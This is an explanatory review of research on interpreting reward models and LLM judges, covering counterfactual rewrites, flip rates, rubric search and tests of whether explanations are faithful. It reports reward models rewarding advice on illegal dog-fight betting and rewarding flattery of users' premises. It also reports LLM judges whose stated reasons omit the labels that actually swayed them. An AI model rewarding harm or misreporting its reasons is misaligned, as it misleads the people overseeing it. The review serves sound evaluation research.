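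Sham edits do not always change a model's judgement. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge compare research proposals. They planted realistic flaws in some proposals and made sham edits in the same style to others. The judge declared a tie in all 120 comparisons between an original and its sham edit, but clearly preferred the originals to the flawed versions. Allowing ties probably helped, because it lets a judge ignore small differences. A reward model's score will change after almost any edit, so sham edits are especially useful for testing reward models.

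A sham edit and a double rewrite both control for what the rewriter does regardless of its instructions, such as correcting typos, but not for changes that accompany the attribute. A paraphrase of a short answer is still short, so it can't show whether a more detailed answer won because of its detail or its length.

### Checking the rewrites

People can also write the counterfactuals. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to change one aspect of a restaurant review (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. The edits expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five other workers then labelled every aspect of each text, which would show whether an edit meant to change only the food had also changed the service. The labels matched the goal of the edit 99 percent of the time.

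Since people also rated every text, the dataset shows how a model's sensitivity compares with theirs. Changing the service from bad to good raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, and one language model's predictions by 1.42. Even human edits were not always small, because many editors had to rewrite much of the review to reach their goal. Nobody labelled the texts for length or tone.

Gat and colleagues assessed ChatGPT's rewrites by measuring the distance between the effect each rewrite implied and the effect implied by the human edit. The average error was 0.32 for ChatGPT with simple instructions and 0.58 for a different real review that had the desired aspects. Averaging ten rewrites per review reduced ChatGPT's error only to 0.29, so most of the error did not come from random variation between rewrites, although some of it may reflect peculiarities of the human edits.

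*LIBERTy* (2026) objects that this comparison rewards language models for editing as people do rather than for isolating a causal effect. Language models' rewrites did much worse on its benchmark, which derives the correct counterfactuals from a known process for generating the texts. Human edits are still a useful check on whether a rewriter changed the right thing, but human editors can share the rewriter's mistaken assumptions about what should stay the same.

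In their search for biases, Wang and colleagues used rewriters from several providers. This guards against quirks in one model's rewriting, but not quirks that all the models share. They also had GPT-5-mini grade whether each pair differed only in the intended attribute, and most pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

Rewrites may receive high grades like these despite subtle unintended changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gave LLM judges passages with a deliberately altered meaning, such as "often" changed to "always". The judges wrongly approved the alteration more often when it was part of a broader rewrite, with increases of 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the judge. One judge mentioned the change but called it minor. Giving the judges a checklist of what to compare sharply reduced the errors, although one judge, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. An investigator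 who uses an LLM to check rewrites should therefore ask about specific properties, such as facts, certainty, length and tone, instead of asking whether anything else changed.

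## Summarising many comparisons to describe and compare models

To describe a model rather than a single choice, an investigator can rewrite the responses in many comparisons and count how often each attribute reverses the preference. Jiang and colleagues call this share the preference flip rate and calculate it separately for the two sides:

chosen-side rate = comparisons in which r(x, A′) < r(x, B) ÷ all comparisons,

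rejected-side rate = comparisons in which r(x, B′) > r(x, A) ÷ all comparisons.

A′ is the chosen response made worse on one attribute, and B′ is the rejected response made better on the same attribute. If making the chosen response less harmless (A′) flips the preference in 120 of 300 comparisons, the chosen-side rate for harmlessness is 40 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 34 to 46 percent, so small differences between attributes could be due to chance.

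### Comparing three reward models

Jiang and colleagues used the flip rate to compare three small reward models released in early 2023 by OpenAssistant, an open-source community. The first, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023), which Jiang and colleagues call v1, appeared in January. The second, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), or v2, followed on 1 February. Both have 0.4 billion parameters. The third, *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), or pythia, appeared in April and has 1.4 billion.

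They sampled 500 comparisons from each of their three datasets and kept those in which all three models preferred the same response, because the rewriter needs a single chosen response to make worse. This filter lets every model score the same rewrites, but it also removes the comparisons on which the models disagree, where their priorities may differ most.

Flip rates can be higher for one model than another on every attribute, so Jiang and colleagues compared the order of the attributes instead. They used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which considers every pair of attributes in turn. Fifteen attributes form 105 pairs. If two models put C of these pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, with no ties, then

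τ = (C − D) / 105.

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.60 means that the two models' rankings put 84 pairs in the same order and 21 in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings of 15 items have a τ between about −0.38 and 0.38 in 95 percent of cases, so a value in that range is weak evidence that the rankings are similar.

| Dataset and side | v1 and v2 | v1 and pythia | v2 and pythia |
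|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, chosen | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Harmlessness, rejected | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Helpfulness, chosen | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Helpfulness, rejected | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2, chosen | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| HelpSteer2, rejected | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Sixteen of the 18 correlations are between 0.47 and 0.79, so the models mostly rank the attributes in a similar order. They differ more in how often they reverse their preferences. When the rewriter improved rejected responses from HelpSteer2, pythia reversed its preference much more often than the other two models for all 15 attributes. This looks more like the result of narrow margins than of a separate sensitivity to each one.

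Both exceptions involve v2 and the chosen responses in the harmlessness dataset, where v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoid-to-answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Jiang and colleagues regard this as an encouraging check on the method, because the flip rates reflected a known difference between the models. Model v2 had trained on that dataset and, they state, the other two had not.

OpenAssistant's records support this for v1 and v2. They list HH-RLHF, a collection by the AI company Anthropic that contains both the harmlessness and the helpfulness dataset, among the data for v2 but not for v1. According to OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, v2 agreed with the human choice on 69.25 percent of held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, while v1 agreed on 55.62 percent, little better than guessing.

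The case is less clear for pythia. A larger relative, OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, was trained on a tenth of Anthropic's data, among other data, so pythia may have been trained on some of it too. Jiang and colleagues also appear to have drawn their comparisons from the training portions of the datasets. If so, v2 may have been trained on some of the pairs they tested it on, and its flip rates on new pairs could be different.

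### Two sides, two rankings

The correlations between a model's chosen-side and rejected-side rankings are weak, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49. Only the highest, for v2 on the harmlessness dataset, is higher than unrelated rankings would usually produce.

Averaging the two rates into one sensitivity score would therefore hide most of the information. The rates can differ for ordinary reasons. Changing a preferred polite refusal into instructions for a crime can make it lose, but if the rejected response was already harmless, making it more harmless gives it no advantage.

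The weak correlation between each model's two sides also casts doubt on the similarity between models. It averages only 0.23, while two different models correlate at 0.60 on average on the same side. The models may look similar because all three scored the same rewrites. If GPT-4o made large edits for one attribute and small edits for another, the first attribute would tend to rank higher for every model, regardless of the models' preferences. The two sides use different rewrites, which could explain why their rankings correlate so weakly. Differences between the two tasks could also explain this, so a better test would be to repeat one side with a second rewriter and check whether each model's ranking stays the same.

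### Choosing a representative example

Thirty flip rates give little idea of what a model actually does with a piece of text. Jiang and colleagues therefore look for a comparison that illustrates the overall pattern:

1. For each rewrite in a comparison, they subtract the reward of the response that should lose after the rewrite from the reward of the one that should win. This is r(x, B) − r(x, A′) on the chosen side and r(x, B′) − r(x, A) on the rejected side.
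2. They rank the 15 attributes by this difference, which gives a local ranking for each side.
3. They calculate τ between the local ranking and the model's global ranking by flip rate.
4. They select the comparison with the highest τ. To illustrate one model, they add the values for the two sides. To compare two models, they add the values for both models on one side.

The rival's reward is the same for all the rewrites on one side, so the original margin has no influence on the local ranking.

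This procedure finds a good illustration, but a close match is not evidence that the global pattern is typical. Even if the local rankings were random, the closest match among 300 would probably correlate with the global ranking at about 0.5. The average τ across all the comparisons would measure how closely they generally resemble the summary.

For v2 on the harmlessness dataset, the procedure selected the question about betting on dog fights. The reward of the evasive chosen response fell most when the rewriter worsened its avoid-to-answer, relevance, harmlessness or sensitivity. All of these changes except the one to sensitivity flipped the preference. Three of the four attributes are also among those with the highest flip rates for v2.

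The comparison that best matched the summary still contradicted it on neutrality, one of the four leading attributes in v2's global ranking. The less neutral version was one of the disrespectful rewrites that raised the reward.

Adding arguments against betting to the rejected response raised its reward, but so did adding detailed advice on how to identify a winning dog. GPT-4o had added this advice when asked to improve avoid-to-answer and sensitivity. In one case, the response with the advice scored higher than the original chosen response. The reward model was therefore rewarding help with an illegal bet, though someone who read only the attribute names might take these results as signs of a careful model.

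### The same choice for different reasons

The two models in the phone-number case, where both preferred the response that gave away no private information, were v1 and v2. The five rewrites that lowered each model's reward most were for these attributes, in order:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | Appropriateness (flip) | Sensitivity (flip) |
| | Sensitivity (flip) | Informativeness (flip) |
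| | Relevance (flip) | Helpfulness |
| | Assertiveness (flip) | Harmlessness |
| Fifth largest | Informativeness (flip) | Relevance |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 fails to identify the privacy concern and prioritises manner and helpfulness. The first claim is too strong, because v1 did respond to the rewrite for sensitivity, which caused its second-largest fall in reward and flipped its preference.

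The results better support a more modest conclusion, that v1 would also stop preferring the private response because of its manner, since it preferred a response that tried to find the owner over less appropriate and less assertive versions of the private one. For v2, neither attribute was among the top five. A benchmark that counts correct choices would score both models the same on this pair, although they would probably choose differently if the safe response were rude. The caveat about margins still applies to the number of flips, but not to the order of the attributes, which is the better evidence here.

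### From one rude phrase to a wider test

Jiang and colleagues also scored the dog-fight rewrites with two larger models that ranked among the best on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. NCSOFT trained the first, *Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B* (July 2024), to resist common evaluation biases, according to NC Research's *Model Card for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B*. Skywork (2024) released the second, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, in October.

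Skywork's and NCSOFT's models both lowered the reward when the rewriter called the user an "irresponsible gambler", and both rewarded the advice on picking winning dogs. They differed on other rewrites of the chosen response. Skywork's model gave a higher reward to a version that offered to help with the harmful activity. NCSOFT's model, like v2, gave a higher reward to the version with "the hell" in it.

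A single sentence is not enough to tell whether a model generally prefers disrespectful responses, so Jiang and colleagues collected 110 evasive responses, such as "What do you mean?", into which GPT-4o had inserted the same phrase. They measured how often each model preferred the rude version to the original.

| Model | Uploaded | Parameters | Preferred the rude version |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia | April 2023 | 1.4 billion | 75% |
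| v2 | February 2023 | 0.4 billion | 56% |
| v1 | January 2023 | 0.4 billion | 51% |
| NCSOFT | July 2024 | 8 billion | 30% |
| Skywork | October 2024 | 8 billion | 15% |

This wider test changes the conclusions suggested by the dog-fight case. With 110 responses, sampling error is about ±9 percentage points for results near 50 percent, so v1 and v2 showed no clear preference for or against the phrase. NCSOFT's model had rewarded the phrase in the dog-fight case but rejected it 70 percent of the time overall. Only pythia, which was not part of the dog-fight case, clearly favoured rudeness.

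The test has an advantage over the flip rate because it compares each rewrite with its own original, so the rival response and the margin don't affect the result. But it doesn't control for added words. "What exactly do you mean?" is also longer than the original, and a model that preferred it as often as the disrespectful rewrite would be rewarding length or emphasis rather than disrespect.

Skywork reports that its model ranked first among models of its size on RewardBench in October 2024, but the model still preferred the rude version about one time in seven. All five models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current reward models.

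### What a flip rate mixes together

Whether a preference flips depends on both the margin and the change in reward. That change depends on how sensitive the model is to the attribute, how much the rewriter changed that attribute, and what else the rewriter changed. The flip rate combines these factors across whichever comparisons the investigator sampled.

Ranking the attributes only partly removes the influence of the margin. In this invented example, two models respond to every rewrite in the same way. Making a response vaguer always lowers its reward by 1.0. Making it less harmless lowers its reward by 5.0 in the 30 percent of comparisons where harm is possible, and has no effect in the rest.

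| | Flip rate for clarity | Flip rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| First model, every margin 0.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Second model, every margin 2.0 | 0% | 30% |

The first model appears sensitive mainly to clarity and the second only to harmlessness, even though their sensitivities are identical. Real margins vary within a dataset, so the distortion would rarely be this extreme, but it can affect any comparison between an attribute with small, frequent effects and one with large, rare effects.

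The size of the edits matters just as much, as Jiang and colleagues showed by testing three versions of the rewriting prompt. The strictest allowed changes only to the words that GPT-4o had linked to the attribute, their usual version asked for changes centred on those words, and the loosest set no limit. These are the results for the helpfulness dataset, where a higher edit distance means the rewriter changed more words.

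| Prompt | Edit distance | Comparisons with a flip on both sides | Comparisons with a non-flip on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listed words | 0.47 | 72% | 79% |
| Centred on the listed words | 0.61 | 80% | 74% |
| No limit | 0.75 | 80% | 13% |

With no limit, only 13 percent of comparisons had a non-flip on both sides. In the other 87 percent, all 15 rewrites of at least one response reversed the preference, whatever attribute they were supposed to change. Flip rates from such rewrites would be close to 100 percent on at least one side and could hardly distinguish between attributes. The same prompt had a weaker effect on the other datasets, where 55 and 71 percent of comparisons still had non-flips on both sides. Flip rates from two studies may therefore differ because the studies used different prompts.

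Edit size also varies between datasets, even with the same prompt. The average distance in meaning between a rewrite and its original was 0.36 for harmlessness and 0.28 for helpfulness, but only 0.07 for HelpSteer2, where responses run to about 800 words. Low flip rates on HelpSteer2 may therefore reflect small edits rather than insensitive models.

The results also depend on the subject of the dataset. A model can react to a loss of harmlessness only if the response could plausibly become harmful, which is far more likely when the user asks about dog fights than when they ask for a recipe. A finding that a model is "sensitive to harmlessness" is therefore specific to the model, the set of prompts and the rewriter used.

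Flip rates are easier to interpret when reported with the typical margin, the size of the edits and the average change in reward for each attribute. The average change in reward, which Reber and colleagues use, does not depend on the margin but still depends on the edits. To reduce the effect of the edits, an investigator can compare attributes only on rewrites of similar size, or compare two models on the same rewrites.

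### A written rubric that predicts the choices

Other methods describe a model as a whole without any rewriting. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2026) introduced one, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which searches for a written rubric that lets an LLM judge imitate a reward model.

A language model proposes rubrics, each with criteria and usually a scoring scheme. The judge applies every rubric to a set of response pairs, and a rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write rubrics that score well, and a revised prompt includes what worked in the last round.

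The measure of disagreement uses probabilities instead of bare choices. If the reward model prefers a response with probability p and the judge prefers it with probability q, the disagreement on that pair is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For p = 0.8, this is 0 if q is also 0.8, about 0.09 if q is 0.6, and about 0.33 if q is 0.4. A judge that picks the right response with the wrong confidence therefore receives a small penalty.

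Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models for two populations. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. One of the best rubrics for A describes concrete content, such as code or lists, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also suggests that the reward model scores responses higher if they sound confident or accept the user's premise. The rubric for B emphasises accuracy and following instructions, and includes a penalty for falsely claiming to have done something, such as sending an email.

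The rubric for another reward model, which compares the appearance of web pages, put visual layout above working features. In one example, the model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

These descriptions are much easier to read than a chart of flip rates, and ARGO can propose criteria that nobody listed in advance. But the descriptions are less precise. Using the rubric for population A, the judge agreed with the reward model on about 76 percent of new pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some of that agreement must come from the judge itself, since a capable language model told only to pick the better response would often agree with a reward model. The increase in agreement over that simple instruction would better measure how much the rubric explains.

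A rubric can also predict choices without identifying their cause. If confident responses in the data tend to be longer, a criterion about confidence could predict the choices of a reward model that rewards only length. Similarly, Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two populations reflects differences in prompts and responses as well as in preferences. Flip rates also depend on the dataset.

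ARGO currently learns one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse when the tasks are as different as sales reports and legal documents. ARGO would combine well with rewriting, which could test the criteria it finds. For example, "accepts the user's premise" is not on the list of 15 attributes, but a rewriter could add or remove it in individual responses to test whether it affects the reward or is only correlated with something that does.

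### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every possible single-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored all the tokens in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. This gives a complete ranking that does not depend on a rewriter that could make unwanted changes, a rival response that sets the margin, or a list of attributes that limits the findings.

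Two models from the same developer produced very different lists. The one built on Gemma gave its highest rewards to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own). The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly violent words and slurs, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code.

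Both models also gave very low rewards to some words for minority groups, and a comparison with human rankings suggests that this is a fault. Christian and colleagues compared how models and people ranked about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. They suggest this is probably because such words appear unusually often in the unsafe examples that reward models are trained to reject. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, so the fact that the gap is large is more informative than its exact value.

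On these items, the average τ was 0.55 between the rankings of two reward models and 0.29 between a model's ranking and the human ranking. The models' rankings are therefore closer to one another than to the visitors' ranking, but they still differ considerably.

The method also shows that rewards depend on how the question is framed. When Christian and colleagues changed "best" to "worst", non-committal answers such as "depends" still scored well and most fragments of code still scored badly, so the ranking did not simply reverse.

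The method is limited to one-word answers, which cannot be well organised, padded, polite or partly correct, so it cannot examine most of the attributes tested by rewriting answers. An algorithm that searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns, but many of its results were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write.

The rankings have nevertheless helped to explain why reward models differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) extended the test to 54 versions of the question. On positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The underlying language models already differed in the same way.

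To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both starting points on identical preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that was not enough for reward models built on the Qwen model family.

The base model may therefore account for some differences in flip rates that seem to come from the preference data. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, v1 and v2 share a base model, and on HelpSteer2 their attribute rankings were more similar to each other than to pythia's. For chosen responses in the harmlessness dataset, however, v1's ranking was close to pythia's and far from v2's, so the training data seem to have mattered more there than the shared base model.

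## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A rewrite that flips a preference shows how the model behaves on that pair, but an explanation based on the flip, such as "the model preferred A because A was more helpful", could still be false. The rewriter may have changed something besides helpfulness, or a second rewrite for helpfulness might have had no effect. An LLM judge's stated reasons for its verdict need testing even more, because they don't come from an experiment.

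He and colleagues test explanations in three ways:

- **Intervention test:** If a rewriter changes the attribute, does the reward move in the direction the explanation predicts?
- **Prediction test:** Can a reader of the explanation predict which response the model chose?
- **Difference test:** Do the two responses really differ in the way the explanation describes?

An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others, as the carpet example shows.

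| Explanation of why A won | Intervention | Prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives instructions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A is more polite | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A does not recommend mixing dangerous products | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A is more polite than B, so a reader who thinks the model rewards politeness will correctly predict that A won. But making B more polite lowered its reward, and making A less polite raised A's. The explanation is therefore wrong about the direction in which politeness affects the reward. Only the intervention test, which is the most direct measure of faithfulness, reveals this. The other two tests are still useful because they reject explanations like the last one, which is true of both responses.

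### Training an explainer on test results

He and colleagues' system, RewardExplainer, uses the intervention test to produce training data. The explainer is a small language model. It reads a prompt and two responses, is told which one a particular reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviour that may have earned the higher reward. Training has five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes descriptions for 4,825 response pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them. GPT-4o's instructions ask for the reward model's reasons, including bad ones such as padding, and not for a judgement of which response is better.
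2. The explainer writes four sets of descriptions for each of 4,000 pairs, and the system removes repetitions.
3. A rewriter adds each described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, using the evidence-guided method described earlier.
4. A description passes if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it. For each pair, the system collects the descriptions that pass, and an equal number that fail at least one of the two tests.
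5. Direct preference optimisation trains the explainer to write descriptions like those that passed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts, one better than the other, without first training a reward model to score them. Let M⁺ be the descriptions that passed and M⁻ those that failed. The method gives any set of descriptions M the score

s(M) = β log(π(M | x) / π₀(M | x)),

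where x is the prompt with its two responses, π is the probability that the explainer gives to writing M, π₀ is that probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Training then minimises

−log σ(s(M⁺) − s(M⁻)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with s in place of the reward. At the start both scores are 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes M⁺ 148 times more probable and M⁻ 148 times less probable, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to 0.31. In a text of 40 tokens, raising the probability of each token by about 13 percent is enough to make the whole text 148 times more probable. A smaller β lets the explainer move further from its starting point.

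In one example, a user asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The reward model gave 4.812 to a response that worked through the steps incorrectly and concluded that v is 24, and 2.391 to a response that only stated, also wrongly, that v is 4. The explainer's hypothesis was that the model rewarded the step-by-step explanation. Adding such an explanation to the short answer raised its reward by 1.312, and removing it from the long answer lowered that reward by 3.586, more than the original gap between the two scores. The model therefore seems to have preferred the longer answer because it showed its working.

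### Results on unseen pairs

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions for each. The reader in the prediction test was a language model. It was given one description and the two responses in random order, and had to pick the response that would score higher if the description were the only criterion, or declare a tie. For the difference test, a language model graded each set of descriptions from 0 to 2 on whether they distinguished the responses, were neither too broad nor too narrow, and had the right direction.

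These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX, with an explainer built on Qwen3-4B.

| Source of the descriptions | Adding raises reward | Removing lowers reward | Both | Choice predicted | Difference grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from the fixed list | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% | 1.29 |
| Explainer before DPO | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% | 1.33 |
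| Explainer after DPO | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% | 1.65 |

Imitation brought the explainer roughly level with GPT-4o, and DPO improved it further. The comparison before and after DPO is the best evidence that feedback from the reward model helps, because the explainer and its description format are otherwise the same. The gains over GPT-4o were smaller for the other two reward models, where 41 and 45 percent of the best explainers' descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35 and 38 percent of GPT-4o's. For one of these reward models, He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the improvement over GPT-4o was statistically significant each time.

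Even so, more than half of the trained explainer's descriptions failed at least one of the two tests, for every reward model and every version of the explainer. Some of these failures may be accurate descriptions. Suppose a reward model gives a higher reward for stating the answer at the beginning or at the end, but nothing extra for doing both. Removing either statement from a response that has both would leave the reward unchanged, so a correct description would fail. But someone who reads three descriptions can't tell which are right, so it is safer to treat them as hypotheses to test.

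An explanation can also pass and still be incomplete. In another example, a user asked which of three animals were predators and which were prey. The higher-scoring response classed the elephant as neither, while the other classed it as prey. The explainer's three descriptions concerned labels, additional context and clarifying ambiguous categories. All three passed, but none covered the difference in how the responses classed the elephant. Made separately, the three additions raised the lower-scoring response's reward by 1.211, 0.742 and 0.297. Even if these effects could be added together, they would close only 61 percent of the gap between the two rewards.

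### Problems with the comparison

The 21 percent for the fixed list is not a fair measure of Jiang and colleagues' method, which tests all 15 attributes. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair and pick three attributes in advance, so the result measures how well GPT-4o can guess which attributes matter. A fairer comparison would test all 15, select the three with the largest effects, and check those three on fresh rewrites. That would require far more rewriting than the trained explainer, which needs none after training, so the explainer's real advantage may be efficiency.

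The fixed list's scores are also suspiciously low. If rewards moved up or down at random, each one-way test would succeed about half the time, but the list's attributes succeeded only 27 and 28 percent of the time. Many probably failed before the reward model scored anything, because the screening step rejects any attribute that applies to both responses, and broad attributes such as clarity often do.

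Screening may also account for much of the improvement from training. Among descriptions that passed the adding test, the share that also passed the removing test was 77 percent for the fixed list, 78 percent for GPT-4o and 74 percent after DPO. This share would probably have risen if the explainer had mainly learned what the reward model responds to. The figures fit the simpler account that it learned to write descriptions that clearly apply to one response and not the other. That is a real improvement, but more in describing how the responses differ than in explaining the reward model.

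A control with sham edits is especially important because any change in reward counts as a success, but He and colleagues did not use one. They used random edits only to grade the quality of the rewriting, not to measure how often such edits change the reward in the predicted direction. Adding a behaviour usually lengthens the worse response, and removing one usually shortens the better response. Many descriptions that never mention length could therefore pass the test even if the reward depended only on length.

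Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that passing the removing test is weak evidence for a description, since almost any damage to a good response can lower its reward. Their random edits of the chosen response produced at least one flip in 84 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 86 percent for HelpSteer2, compared with 81 and 83 percent for the attribute-based rewrites. However, the random edits changed the meaning more, so they were not a proper sham control.

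Another problem is that He and colleagues used the intervention test to produce both the training data and the main score. They used GPT-5.4-mini as the rewriter in training and GPT-5-mini in the evaluation, which gives some protection against learning the quirks of one rewriter. But if both models tend to add useful facts when asked to "provide additional context", the explainer could learn that this phrase succeeds, whether or not context itself raises the reward model's score. He and colleagues found that the three descriptions for a pair rarely resembled one another, but the explainer could still use the same successful phrases for many different pairs. Scoring the descriptions with rewrites by people, or with double rewrites, would be a more independent test.

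The difference grades depend on how well a language model assesses explanations, which varies greatly with the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, and faithful explanations received barely higher ratings than unfaithful ones. The best judge ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 97 percent of the time when the question was whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. The average grades from He et al.'s grader ranged from 0.66 to 1.65, so it did not approve everything, but a question about a specific consequence might still be more reliable than a general grade.

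### Predicting new choices

A more basic weakness of the 92 percent choice-prediction score is that the explainer was given the winning response's identity, so its description could identify the winner without giving the reason it won. For example, "uses numbered steps" identifies the winner if only that response has numbered steps, even if the reward model ignores them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations in words can leak the output that the reader is supposed to predict.

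A better test asks the reader to predict the model's choices on related cases that the explanation does not cover. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this test on 18 language models, and also measured how well readers did without the explanation. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The baseline matters because a capable reader can often guess what a model will do without the explanation. This would also apply to reward models, since a reader could often predict the choice by picking the better response.

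The models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted their decisions on cases that differed in one or two details. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11 to 37 percent. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

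However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to continue again.

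Training does not necessarily solve this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested whether the explanations helped readers predict that behaviour on altered prompts. The explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. RewardExplainer explains a model other than itself and learns from different feedback, so it may not have the same fault. But its high score comes from the original pairs, and only a test on altered pairs would show whether its descriptions generalise.

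### Reasons given by LLM judges

An LLM judge can explain its own verdict, so a separate explainer may be unnecessary if those explanations are faithful. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by attaching invented labels to pairs of responses, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. The study then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge picked a response when it had the favoured label, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. Each test used 100 pairs, either answers to factual questions or short pieces of creative writing.

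| Judge | Label | Task | Change in choices (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative writing | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Creative writing | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The first two judges never mentioned a label that clearly affected their choices. Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity, although it had almost no effect. A judge's stated reasons can therefore omit a real cause or include a false one. All six judges in the study are now old, so the rates may not apply to current models, but the test is easy to repeat.

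In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a similar experiment with five small judges, using pairs of summaries with the same content. They report that false labels changed the explanations substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 are hard to believe, because on their scale they would mean that the two explanations' embeddings pointed in largely opposite directions, which is very unlikely for two explanations of the same choice. In the most susceptible judges, uninformative badges affected the explanations about as much as true or false labels did, so some of the change may be a reaction to any new text in the prompt.

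Tapwal and colleagues propose a more promising remedy. The judge first writes notes on each summary with quoted evidence, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only the notes. When they first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the ordinary judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, while judges with fixed notes changed 5 to 22 percent. Some of this stability may come from ties, which the judges with fixed notes declared for most pairs when they saw no labels. Notes written before the verdict can at least influence it, unlike a reason written afterwards.

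Other researchers test whether a judge's reasons are sound, rather than whether they are faithful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing, frequently pick the right response but give a flawed critique. *R-Align* (2026) calls this spurious correctness. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train such models to prefer critiques that are valid and consistent with the verdict. But a sound critique can still be unfaithful. A judge that always picks the longer response could learn to correctly point out that the winner contains more accurate facts. Training for soundness alone could make such a bias harder to notice.

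Counterfactuals that models write about themselves are easier to check. An investigator can ask a judge to rewrite the losing response so that it would win, then submit the new pair in a fresh conversation so that the earlier verdict can't influence the result. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested seven language models in this way on other tasks, such as changing a maths problem so that its answer would be 25. Nearly all of them could consistently write a counterfactual, but they often did not give the intended answer when given the altered problem.

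The earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, which found that such counterfactuals usually change too much or too little, also examined why they fail. To test whether the model's predictions were too unstable to anticipate, the researchers reworded the prediction task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. They found that 91.4 percent of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable predictions do not explain most of the model's failures to predict its own behaviour.

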